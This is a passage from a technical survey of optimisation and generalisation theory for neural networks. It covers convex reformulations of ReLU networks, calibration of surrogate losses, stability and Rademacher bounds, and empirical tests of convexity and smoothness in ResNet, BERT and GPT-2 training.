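For a fixed rank, the count is polynomial in n. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard solver by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where d is the input dimension, and note that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP. The rank is small in convolutional networks, whose units each take only a small patch of the image as input, but the bound can still be impractically large. For 3 × 3 filters on one colour channel, r is 9, and with only 1,000 patches the factor (n/r)^(3r) is about 10⁵⁵.

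### Sampling patterns and other extensions

In practice, researchers solve the program with a small sample of patterns, usually by drawing random weight vectors and recording which examples each activates. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) bounds the resulting error for inputs with independent, normally distributed entries and n proportional to d. With high probability, the sampled program's minimum is at most C·√log(2n) times the true minimum, for some constant C, which is 2.8C times for n = 1,000. The theorem requires at least 320·(√(n/d) + 1)²·log(n/δ) units, where δ sets the probability of failure, or about 14,700 for n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. In an experiment with 300 examples in 10 dimensions, about 30 units were enough.

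Sampling can also give a much worse result than SGD, as Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) note in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*. They first train a network by ordinary means, then fix its patterns and output weights and solve a convex program for the hidden weights. The trained network is a candidate solution, so solving the program cannot raise the objective. Their penalty limits how fast the network's output changes with its input, which makes the network more robust to small input changes. This limit is unrelated to L and G.

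*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) extends the exact programs to leaky ReLU and absolute-value units, convolutional networks and networks with several outputs. The programs grow with depth because, for example, *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) handles three-layer convolutional networks with a group of variables for every combination of a first-layer and a second-layer pattern, so the number of groups is the product of the two pattern counts.

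Sparse weights reduce the number of possible patterns, as *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out. If each unit uses only two of 100 inputs, 100 examples allow at most 4,950 · 200 = 990,000 patterns, compared with the 1.3 × 10³⁰ in the table. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives an exact convex form for networks without activation functions. This form optimises over completely positive matrices, which are products BBᵀ where B has no negative entries. The set of these matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard in general, so an exact convex form is not always easier to solve.

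The largest application so far avoids the problem of depth by not training the deep network. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, freeze a language model of up to 8 billion parameters and train a two-layer network on its features to recognise which of two answers people prefer. They solve the convex program with sampled patterns and squared error, then freeze the hidden layer and refit the output weights with a logistic loss, which is last-layer training. Their method took as little as 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimization, a standard method that updates the language model. The convergence guarantees cover only the two-layer network.

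None of the exact programs requires a Lipschitz or smooth loss, because the theorems compare two minimum values and do not count training steps. Squared error therefore qualifies without any bound on the outputs. A Lipschitz constant does matter when the convex program is solved with subgradient steps, since the basic theorem for that method requires a value for G.

### What ordinary training finds

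SGD on the original weights does not solve the convex program, although the original problem and the convex program have the same minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that every point where SGD can settle (a Clarke stationary point, which extends the idea of a zero gradient to functions with kinks) is a global minimum of a smaller convex program that contains only some of the patterns. SGD can therefore end at the best network for those patterns even when other patterns would give a much lower loss. In Pilanci and Ergen's experiment with five data points on a line, most SGD runs with 8 hidden units got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it as the width grew to 50.

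The width needed to avoid this can be exponential. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and weight decay. If the training inputs are mutually orthogonal, a unit's pattern never changes during training and a global minimum requires units with two particular patterns, so the random initialization must contain both. With 100 examples with non-zero labels, a million hidden units and weight decay below a threshold that depends on the data, training misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹.

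They also construct data, in any dimension from three up, on which training from a small enough random start leads to a suboptimal solution at every width of at least two, with probability at least 1 − (¾)^m. The trained network nearly fits the data but behaves like a single unit, while two different units would give a lower objective. This does not contradict Chizat and Bach, who fix the starting distribution and then let the width grow, because the start here must be smaller than a threshold that depends on the particular units drawn and may shrink as the width increases.

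Missing the exact minimum may not matter much. Boursier and colleagues suspect that the weights are often only slightly larger than necessary, but do not prove it. For normally distributed inputs, Kim and Pilanci prove that the points where gradient methods settle are also within a factor C·√log(2n) of the minimum, if fewer than half of the randomly chosen starting patterns change during training. This condition held in their tests of gradient descent on random data and on handwritten digits. It is unlikely to hold for the small starting weights described above, because the active units then turn to a common direction early in training.

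## From low training loss to few errors on new data

A convergence theorem bounds the average loss on the training examples. For a classifier, what usually matters more is the error rate on new data, the share of new inputs it mislabels. Bounding that error rate takes two more steps, one from loss to errors and one from training examples to new ones.

### Losses that bound the error count

With two classes, a classifier makes an error when the margin yz is zero or negative. The 0–1 loss counts these errors by assigning 1 to each such example and 0 to all others. It is flat except for one jump, so its gradient is useless for training. Training programs therefore minimise a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise.

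The hinge loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever yz ≤ 0. The average hinge loss is therefore at least the error rate, so an average of 0.05 means at most 5% errors. The logistic loss is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693 whenever yz ≤ 0, so its average has to be divided by log 2 to bound the error rate. In the earlier last-layer example, 20,000 steps guaranteed a training loss of at most 0.114, so at most 16.4% of the training examples are misclassified. Dividing by log 2 also works for cross-entropy with any number of classes, because a misclassified example has p_y ≤ ½ and hence a loss of at least log 2.

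This bound is weak when the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.325. Dividing by 0.693 gives an error bound of 47%, although the best classifier disagrees with only 10% of the labels. A better approach is to compare the loss and the error rate with their lowest possible values.

### Calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, prove a general inequality of this kind. The excess error is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could reach, and the excess loss is the same difference for the expected surrogate loss. For every non-negative loss φ(yz), every classifier and every data distribution,

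ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

where the function ψ depends only on the loss. No larger ψ would work for all distributions.

The inequality is useful if ψ is positive for every positive excess error, which is true exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated. A loss is classification-calibrated if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, restricting the output to the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest expected loss. Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at yz = 0 and has a negative slope there. The hinge loss meets both conditions because its only kink is at yz = 1 and its slope at yz = 0 is −1.

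If a loss has a kink at zero, minimizing it can fail to identify the more likely label, even if the loss is convex and decreasing. An example is the loss that equals exp(−2yz) for yz ≤ 0 and exp(−yz) for yz > 0, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and z is the network's output. Whether the label +1 has probability 0.4 or 0.6, the output that minimizes the expected loss is 0, so its sign does not show which label is more likely.

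For a convex calibrated loss φ, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), where H(q) is the lowest expected loss when the label +1 has probability q. For several losses, the table lists ψ and the largest excess loss that guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Excess loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.100 |
| Logistic | ½[(1+θ)·log(1+θ) + (1−θ)·log(1−θ)] | 0.005 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1−θ²) | 0.005 |
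| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.010 |
| Sigmoid (not convex) | θ/2 | 0.050 |

Suppose the expected logistic loss is 0.02 above its lowest possible value. Since ψ(0.2) = 0.0201, the excess error is less than 0.2. If the best classifier has an error rate of 10%, the trained one is only guaranteed to have an error rate below 30%. With the hinge loss, the same excess of 0.02 guarantees an error rate of at most 12%.

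The logistic guarantee improves if the labels are rarely ambiguous. If the more likely label always has probability at least 0.9, each misclassified input adds at least 0.8 to the excess error and at least ψ(0.8) = 0.368 to the excess loss. The excess error is then at most 0.8/0.368 ≈ 2.2 times the excess loss, or about 4 percentage points in this example.

Calibration does not extend directly to adversarial classification, where an attacker may shift every input slightly. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) shows that minimising the loss also minimises the error rate in this setting if ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0) for some α. No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity makes the average at least φ(0). A sigmoid loss shifted to the right meets it.

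### Label noise and limited models

The calibration theorem compares the classifier with the best of all possible functions, but training can only reach functions that the model can represent. This difference matters when labels are noisy. Random label errors with a probability below ½ do not change which label is more likely, so minimising a calibrated loss still gives the right sign if the model can choose the output for each input freely, which a linear model cannot do.

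Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that this restriction can make a broad class of convex losses fail, including the logistic and exponential losses. For every noise rate between 0 and ½, they construct data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Minimising the loss on this data with noisy labels gives a classifier that misclassifies half of the clean examples.

A small version of their construction has four examples with the correct label +1: one at (1, 0), two at (0.01, −0.01) and one at (0.01, 0.05). Their mirror images through the origin have the label −1, so a bias term does not help. The weights (1, 0) classify all eight correctly. But if each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the expected logistic loss is lowest at weights of about (2.3, 18.8). These weights give the two examples at (0.01, −0.01) an output of −0.165, so they misclassify those examples and their mirror images.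 Their expected loss is 0.568, compared with at least 0.588 for any weights that classify all eight correctly.

Without noise, the first weight could keep growing until every example was classified correctly. With noise, a large first weight gives a high loss on the wrongly labelled copies of (1, 0), so it stays near 2.3 and adds only 0.023 to the outputs of the other examples. The second weight then determines the signs of those outputs, and raising the output at (0.01, 0.05) reduces the loss there by more than it increases the loss on the other two.

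Mansour, Nock and Williamson argued in 2023 that the cause is the linear model rather than the loss. In this example, a wide enough network with a hidden layer could output 2.2 for every positive example and −2.2 for every negative one. These outputs classify every example correctly. They also minimise the noisy logistic loss, because they correspond to a probability of 0.9 for the correct label.

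Another way to handle the noise is to change the loss, and in 2015 van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proposed the "unhinged" loss 1 − yz. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, its expected value is 0.9·(1 − yz) + 0.1·(1 + yz) = 1 − 0.8yz, so the noise only makes the slope smaller. The loss can decrease forever as the weights grow, so training must limit the length of the weight vector. In the example, the best weights of any fixed length point in the direction (1.03, 0.03) and classify all eight examples correctly.

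Noise is harmless in this way whenever φ(yz) + φ(−yz) is constant. The sigmoid loss has this property. A convex loss with this property must also be concave, so it must be a straight line. The unhinged loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz but can be negative, so theorems that assume a non-negative loss do not cover it.

### From training examples to new ones

Training chooses the weights to fit the training examples, so the average loss on them is usually lower than the expected loss on new data. One way to bound the gap is to measure how flexible the set of possible functions is. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions f is

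the average, over random signs ε₁, …, εₙ, of the largest possible value of ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ),

where each sign is +1 or −1 with probability ½. A single function has complexity 0. A set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the inputs has complexity at least n, since some function matches any signs drawn.

Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, restates the standard result. If all functions in the set have values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

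expected value ≤ average on the sample + (2/n)·complexity + √(9·log(2/δ)/(2n)).

To bound the loss on new data, this inequality must be applied to the losses rather than the network outputs. If every ℓ(·, yᵢ) is L-Lipschitz, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the outputs. This contraction inequality allows a different function for each example, but the same L must hold for all of them. That is exactly the Lipschitz part of the per-label assumption, and convexity is not needed.

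The proof replaces the losses with the outputs one example at a time. Averaging over the sign ε₁ leaves half of the largest value, over pairs of functions f and f′, of

ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) − ℓ(f′(x₁), y₁) + (the remaining terms for f) + (the remaining terms for f′).

The two losses differ by at most L·|f(x₁) − f′(x₁)|. Swapping f and f′ does not change the remaining terms, so we can drop the absolute value. This gives the original expression with L·f(x₁) in place of the loss on the first example.

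For a linear model with weights of length at most B and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity is at most B√n. With B = 10, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the middle term of the bound is 2 · 10/√50,000 = 0.089, and with δ = 0.01 the last term is 0.022. The hinge loss can exceed 1, but if we cap it at 1, the capped loss is still 1-Lipschitz and at least as large as the 0–1 loss. If the average training hinge loss is 0.05, the error rate on new data is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.089 + 0.022 = 0.161, or 16.1%.

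The same calculation applies to a network in the near-linear regime. If the weights stay within distance r of their random start, the output gradient at that start has length at most 1, and the linear approximation is accurate to within e, then the middle term is at most 2L·(r/√n + e). For the softplus network with r = 10 and 62,500 hidden units, e is at most 0.05, so with a 1-Lipschitz loss and 50,000 examples this term is at most about 0.189.

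Without a limit on complexity, a Lipschitz loss gives a much weaker guarantee. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, allow unbounded losses and use the fact that the loss of a fixed network is also Lipschitz in the data. Their bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/2) if the evaluation examples are independent of the training examples, as in a held-out test set. Otherwise it shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is the total number of input and output dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images and ten outputs, d is 3,082, and halving this bound would take about 10⁹²⁸ times as many examples.

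### The price of many classes

The simple contraction inequality no longer applies when the network outputs a vector of K logits. Maurer proves a version for losses that are L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, which gives each logit of each example its own random sign and adds a factor of √2. For a linear classifier whose weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most B, with inputs of L2 norm at most 1, the middle term becomes 2√2·L·B·√(K/n). For cross-entropy, L is √2, so the term is 4B·√(K/n). With B = 10 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.57 for 10 classes and 5.7 for 1,000. The value for 1,000 classes is useless in practice, since giving every class the same probability already achieves a loss of 6.9.

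Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, assume instead that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm. They bound the complexity of the losses by L√K times the largest complexity of any single logit, up to logarithmic factors. Maurer's inequality can give a factor of K when each logit has its own weights, so their bound can be smaller by a factor of up to √K, or about 32 for 1,000 classes.

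Maurer's inequality uses the complexity on the actual training inputs, while Foster and Rakhlin's improved bound uses the complexity on the worst possible inputs, which can be larger. They prove that using the worst possible inputs is necessary with an example where each of K outputs is non-zero on only n/K of the inputs. On the actual inputs, each output has a complexity of at most √(n/K), but the complexity of the losses is still about K times as large. For linear classifiers whose weights have a limited total length, *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* proves a bound that grows only logarithmically with K.

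Neither contraction inequality takes into account that training may bring the loss close to zero. Schliserman and Koren (2025) study this case for linear classifiers in *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*. They assume that some weights of total length 1 put the correct logit at least γ above every other logit on all data, and run gradient descent from zero weights.

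They describe a loss by its template, which is the loss written as a function of the K − 1 differences u_j = z_y − z_j between the correct logit and the others. For cross-entropy, the template is log(1 + exp(−u₁) + … + exp(−u_{K−1})). It is smooth in the L∞ norm with a constant that does not depend on K. After T steps, the expected loss on new data is then at most of order

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

where the hidden factors grow only logarithmically with K. The bound shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n because the gradient of a smooth, non-negative loss becomes small when the loss does.

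The bound is larger for a loss that sums a separate term for each difference, such as log(1 + exp(−u₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−u_{K−1})). This template is ¼-smooth in the L2 norm, but its L∞ smoothness constant grows in proportion to K. Schliserman and Koren's upper bound for L2-smooth templates is K times larger than the one for cross-entropy, because the objective can curve K times as much in the weights, which requires a correspondingly smaller step size.

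They also prove that this factor of K is unavoidable for the L2-smooth class as a whole, because for some sum-type losses and some data the expected loss is at least of order K/(γ²T) + K/(γ²n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this expression is 0.2 for K = 1,000, γ = 0.1, a million examples and a million steps, while the corresponding value for cross-entropy is 0.0002. With two classes, such bounds depend only on how fast the loss decays, but with many classes they also depend on the norm in which the template is smooth.

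### Algorithmic stability

Complexity bounds cover every function in a set, including functions that training would never produce, while stability bounds concern only the training method. A method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any input by at most ε, where the expectation is over the method's random choices. The average gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is then at most ε, because a training example differs from a new one only in that it influenced the weights.

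Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove that SGD is stable if the loss on each example is convex, G-Lipschitz and β-smooth in the weights. For step sizes η_t of at most 2/β,

ε ≤ (2G²/n) · (η₁ + … + η_T).

The proof compares two runs on data sets that differ in one example and follows the distance between their weights:

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. For a convex, β-smooth loss and a step of at most 2/β, a gradient step never increases the distance between two weight vectors.
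2. With probability 1/n, they draw the example that differs. Each run moves by at most η_tG, so the distance grows by at most 2η_tG.
3. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes. The Lipschitz bound turns this distance into a difference in loss and contributes the second factor G.

Last-layer training with cross-entropy meets the conditions. If the features have length 1, then G = √2 and β = ½. Training for 20,000 steps of size 0.05 on 50,000 examples gives a bound on the gap of 2 · 2 · 1,000/50,000 = 0.08 for the final weights. The bound for the average iterate is half as large, because the distance between the runs grows gradually.

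If the margin holds on all data, these numbers give a complete guarantee for the earlier example with margin 0.3. The comparison weights have a loss of at most 0.014, the optimization error is at most 0.1 and the stability gap is at most 0.04. The expected loss of the average iterate on new data, averaged over the random choices, is therefore at most 0.154. Dividing by log 2 gives an error rate of at most about 22%.

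A single pass over the data gives a better guarantee. Each of the 50,000 examples is new when SGD uses it, so the basic convergence theorem applies directly to the expected loss. The expected loss is then at most 0.014 + RG/√n = 0.077, which means an error rate of at most 11%. The stability argument also covers repeated passes, which practitioners normally use. More training lowers the optimization error but raises the stability gap. With the best balance and very small steps, the two add up to RG·√(2/n) = 0.089, compared with RG/√n = 0.063 for the single pass.

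Weight decay removes the bound's dependence on training time. For a λ-strongly convex loss and a constant step size of at most 1/β, Hardt and colleagues bound the gap by 2G²/(λn). With λ = 0.001, the gradient bound doubles to 2√2, and the gap is at most 0.32. With steps of size 0.05, the bound without weight decay is tighter for about the first 80,000 steps.

Step 1 of the proof requires a smooth loss. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.05, one gradient step moves two runs from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.04 and 0.04, which increases the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.08. The theorem therefore does not cover the hinge loss, which is not smooth.

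Without convexity, Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound for smooth Lipschitz losses with values between 0 and 1 if the step size at step t is at most c/t. This bound grows with T as T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n. But under this limit the step sizes add up to only about 14c over 500,000 steps, compared with 1,000 in the convex example. With hidden layers, β and G may also be infinite unless something limits the weights.

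### Stability with momentum

Most practical versions of SGD use momentum, which adds a fraction ρ of the previous update direction to the current gradient:

m_t = ρ·m_{t−1} + g_t, W_{t+1} = W_t − η·m_t.

Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum may speed up training but harm performance on new data. Until recently, there was little theory on this question for ordinary convex losses. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists stability bounds for momentum only for strongly convex and non-convex objectives. The strongly convex bound also requires the momentum parameter ρ to be very small. For typical step sizes and weight decay, ρ can be at most of order 1/√(nT), which is about 0.00003 for n = 50,000 examples and T = 20,000 steps, whereas practitioners often use 0.9.

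*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) covers every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, for losses that are non-negative, convex and smooth in the weights. It does not assume a Lipschitz loss, because the value of a smooth, non-negative loss limits its gradient. The bound has the training losses along the run in place of G², so fast training improves stability.

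Momentum worsens the bound on the distance between two runs by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for ρ = 0.9. The theorem also requires a smaller step size:

η ≤ (1 − ρ)²/(β·(1 + ρ)·(3 − ρ)).

For last-layer training with β = ½ and ρ = 0.9, this gives η = 0.005. Each gradient eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − ρ) times its length, so this step size corresponds to 0.05 without momentum, the size used in the example above. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, the expected loss of the average iterate is within order 1/√n of the best expected loss, which is the optimal rate.

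Attia and Koren showed earlier that Nesterov's accelerated method can become exponentially less stable as the number of steps grows, even on a convex, Lipschitz and smooth problem. This seems to contradict the result above, but it concerns full gradients, a momentum parameter that approaches 1 during training, and the worst possible replacement of an example. Lei and colleagues study random examples and a fixed ρ, and they measure the average effect of replacing one example with a new one from the same distribution. This weaker kind of stability is enough to bound the expected gap, but it does not limit the effect of the worst possible replacement.

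## Measuring the assumptions on a real training run

Hidden layers make the training objective non-convex in the weights, but the basic convergence proof needs the convex inequality to hold only between the weights that training visits and the comparison weights U. Anyone who can run the training twice can check whether it did.

### The convexity gap and the convexity ratio

The test takes two runs:

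1. Train the network once and save the final weights as U.
2. Train it again from the same starting weights. At regular intervals, draw a batch of examples and compute its loss at the current weights W_t, its loss at U, and the gradient g_t at W_t.
3. Log both losses, the inner product ⟨g_t, W_t − U⟩ and the length of g_t.

Each logged step requires one extra evaluation of the network, and U takes as much memory as a second copy of the weights. g_t must be the raw gradient even if the run uses momentum or gradient clipping, because convexity is a property of the loss, not the update rule.

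Write F_t for the average loss on batch t. The convexity gap at step t is

gap_t = F_t(W_t) − F_t(U) − ⟨g_t, W_t − U⟩.

For a convex loss this number is never positive. A single positive gap therefore proves that the loss on that batch is not convex, while a negative gap proves nothing about weights that the run did not visit. The convexity ratio pools the whole run:

convexity ratio = (sum of ⟨g_t, W_t − U⟩) / (sum of F_t(W_t) − F_t(U)).

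If the loss is convex and U has the lower total loss, the ratio is at least 1.

The two-weight network z = w₁w₂, with logistic loss and label +1, illustrates the gap and the ratio. Let U = (2, 2). At (0.1, 0.1), close to the saddle, the inner product is 0.189 and the loss difference is 0.670, so the gap is +0.481 and convexity fails. At (1, 1), the inner product is 0.538 and the loss difference is 0.295, so the gap is −0.243. The ratio of the summed inner products to the summed loss differences is 0.727/0.965 = 0.75. The proof sums over all steps, so negative gaps at some steps can offset positive gaps at others.

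The basic proof bounds the average inner product by RG/√T without using convexity. If the measured ratio is c > 0, dividing by c gives

average of F(W_t) − F(U) ≤ (1/c) · RG/√T.

A ratio of 0.5 doubles the bound, and a ratio of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. In the last-layer example, 20,000 steps guaranteed an error of at most 0.1. With a ratio of 0.5, the guarantee becomes 0.2, and getting back to 0.1 takes 80,000 steps. With a ratio of 0.1, the guarantee becomes 1.0, which is worse than the starting loss of 0.693, and getting back to 0.1 takes two million steps. If the ratio is zero or negative, there is no bound.

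The adjusted bound covers the best iterate but not the average iterate. A bound on the average iterate also requires the loss to be convex between iterates, which the ratio does not measure.

### ResNets, BERT and GPT-2

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky made these measurements in *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024). They trained each of four models with both SGD with momentum and AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and is the usual choice for language models. Two of the models were ResNet-18 image classifiers. The other two were the language models BERT, which learns to fill in missing words and has about 110 million weights, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word and has about 124 million.

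| Model and data | Length of training | Convexity ratio | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 200 passes over the data | above 0.5 | less than doubled |
| BERT, web text (C4) | 1 million steps | above 0.1 | less than ten times larger |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | not fixed in steps; rate cut tenfold every 30 passes | negative | no bound |
| GPT-2, the Pile | 1 million steps | negative | no bound |

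Something other than the convex inequality towards this U must explain why the loss kept falling in the ImageNet and GPT-2 runs. For CIFAR-10, the convex proof loses less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other slack in such bounds.

The four ratios are not strictly comparable, because Tran and colleagues restarted their running totals after every pass over the data for the image models but never for the language models. A convergence bound needs the sum over the whole run. The bound also assumes plain SGD with a constant step size, which none of these runs used. A ratio above 0.5 therefore supports one line of the proof but does not show that the theorem applies to that run.

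Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that the key identities of convex analysis often hold in practice, but in their conclusion they write that commonly assumed identities mostly do not hold. The conclusion fits their measurements of smoothness better than their measurements of convexity, which split evenly.

### Which reference point?

The theorem allows any U, so one U with a low loss and a good ratio is enough. If the ratio is negative for one U, the proof may still work with another. In the two-weight network, (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have the same loss, but from the point (1, 1) the ratio is 1.8 for U = (2, 2) and −5.5 for U = (−2, −2). Real networks have many such equivalent solutions, for instance one for each ordering of the hidden units, so the final weights from a run with a different random start are a poor choice of U.

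Two runs that start from the same weights may still end in different places if they see the data in a different order. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (August 2026) follows runs that share their early training and then see different random batches, and describes them as drifting gradually into separate regions, with no single moment at which they part. If a second run ends somewhere else, the ratio mixes failures of convexity with the distance between two good solutions.

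The run's own final weights avoid this problem but bring in another. For plain SGD with a constant step η, the distance formula behind the basic theorem gives an exact identity when U = W_T:

sum of ⟨g_t, W_t − W_T⟩ = ‖W₀ − W_T‖²/(2η) + (η/2) · (sum of ‖g_t‖²).

The right-hand side is positive for any objective, so a positive numerator is not evidence of convexity. Even on a flat loss with purely random gradients, the steps point towards the final point on average, because each step helps determine it. Momentum, AdamW and changing step sizes all break the identity, so a ratio measured with them can still be negative.

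*No Wrong Turns* (2023) measured the cosine of the angle between the negative batch gradient and the direction to the final iterate, and found it was almost always positive across a range of realistic training tasks. Random gradients would also produce a positive cosine, of about 1/√k with k steps left, which is 0.01 with 10,000 steps left and 0.1 with 100. But the measured cosine stayed stable through training instead of rising this way, so random gradients probably don't explain the whole effect.

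Logging with a fresh batch, not the one used for the update, removes most of the bias. The fresh batch's gradient is on average the true gradient at W_t, and the final weights have not adapted to that batch. Fresh batches are easy to find when training makes a single pass over a large data set.

Local measurements look more reassuring than the ratio, but they cover only a small region around the current weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports only a small amount of negative curvature in the Hessian throughout training, and the loss between two possible next updates always appeared convex. Those two points are one step apart, but the proof needs the inequality to hold between W_t and a U that may be a million steps away.

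### Smoothness and the edge of stability

Most theorems for non-convex training replace convexity with β-smoothness, so Tran and colleagues measured that as well. They estimated β by dividing the change in the gradient between consecutive weights by the distance moved. The estimates were often between 10³ and 10⁶. For β in that range, a proof that requires η ≤ 1/β would limit the learning rate to at most 0.001 to 0.000001, whereas the CIFAR-10 run with momentum started at 0.1.

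The estimates also depended on the learning rate. They rose whenever the schedule lowered it, as in the ImageNet run, which cut the rate suddenly. With a constant learning rate, they usually dropped early in training, then rose and leveled off.

This pattern resembles the edge of stability, which Cohen and colleagues described in 2020 for full-batch gradient descent. On a quadratic ½λw² with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the iterates diverge once λ exceeds 2/η. In a neural network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. This threshold is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 after a cut to η = 0.01.

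The measured β therefore depends on the step size, so it cannot be inserted into a theorem as a fixed constant. If a user measures a sharpness of 20 and halves the step size to be safe, the sharpness can rise to 40. UBC's lecture notes *Nonconvex optimization* point out that proving a guaranteed decrease requires a smoothness bound only along the path from one iterate to the next, not a global constant. At the edge of stability, however, even the local condition η ≤ 1/β fails. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) go as far as to state in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that all efficient step sizes in deep learning are large enough to cause instability. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the lack of smoothness as well known and finds that a layer-by-layer version of (L₀, L₁)-smoothness matches measurements better.

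### Steps that point the wrong way

The standard descent argument predicts that each step reduces the loss on average, so the step W_{t+1} − W_t should have a negative inner product with the gradient. Measuring this on the batch that produced the step would be misleading, since the step was computed from that gradient. Tran and colleagues used the gradient at the new weights on the next batch, which had not been used to compute the step, and called the resulting inner product the update correlation.

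On least squares and logistic regression, the update correlation was negative on average, as the theory predicts. It was positive in every deep learning run except GPT-2 on the Pile, and shuffling the data or switching to C4 made it positive for GPT-2 as well.

The loss can fall even when this value is positive. On the quadratic ½w² with η = 1.5, a step from w = 1 moves w to −0.5 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The gradient at the new point is −0.5 and the step was −1.5, so their product is +0.75. The product is positive because the step crossed the minimum. Tran and colleagues suggest that real runs bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine in the same way.

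The quadratic is convex, and its convexity ratio towards the minimum is exactly 2. A run can therefore fail the test of the descent argument and still pass the test of the convex argument, which does not require each step to lower the loss.

The descent argument can be repaired without assuming smoothness. Multiplying each update Δ by a random number s, drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1, makes the expected change in the objective equal the expected inner product of Δ with the gradient at the new weights. This works because the change in the objective is the integral of the slope along the update, and the probability that s exceeds any value t ≥ 0 equals the density of s at t. In tests on GPT-2, the running total of these inner products closely followed the running total of the actual loss changes for both optimisers. Without the random factor, the total of the inner products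 kept increasing while the loss fell.

The length of the full gradient decreased during training in the CIFAR-10 runs, but it hardly decreased with GPT-2 and increased on ImageNet, although the loss was improving. Theorems that guarantee a point with a small gradient do not describe the GPT-2 and ImageNet runs. Kim and Yun criticise gradient length as a measure of progress on theoretical grounds in *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*. They prove that, when measured by average gradient length, the worst case with momentum can be worse than the guarantee without it, even with the best constant step size for each. The theory therefore does little to explain why momentum helps in practice.

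### Loss curves that follow a convex bound

Another test compares the predictions of convex theory with the loss curve, without computing the inner products. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, did this for language models with 124 million and 210 million weights. They used a last-iterate bound for SGD that Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023 for any learning-rate schedule. The bound assumes convexity but not smoothness.

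The experiment compared two learning-rate schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually along half a cosine wave. The other holds it constant, then lowers it to zero during a cooldown, here the final 20% of steps. In practice the loss drops suddenly when the cooldown starts, and the convex bound drops at the same point. The best-iterate bound given in most textbooks does not show this drop.

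A 20% cooldown improves the bound modestly. With a constant step, the bound is RG/√T times a factor that grows with the logarithm of T, about 3.4 after 20,000 steps and 3.9 after a million. With the cooldown, the factor stays near 2.7 regardless of training length.

Training runs also tested the theory's predictions about learning rates. If someone has tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps and then wants to train for 100,000, the bound implies that they should multiply the rate by 0.525 after step 40,000. For a run of 200,000 steps, the factor is 0.375. These adjustments lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Without them, the same gain would have taken an estimated 6% more training for the 100,000-step run and 7.25% more for the 200,000-step run. The bound also predicts that a learning rate that declines steadily from the start should begin about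 twice as high as one with a 20% cooldown. The measured factor matched almost perfectly, and the steadily declining schedule ended at a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the schedule with a cooldown.

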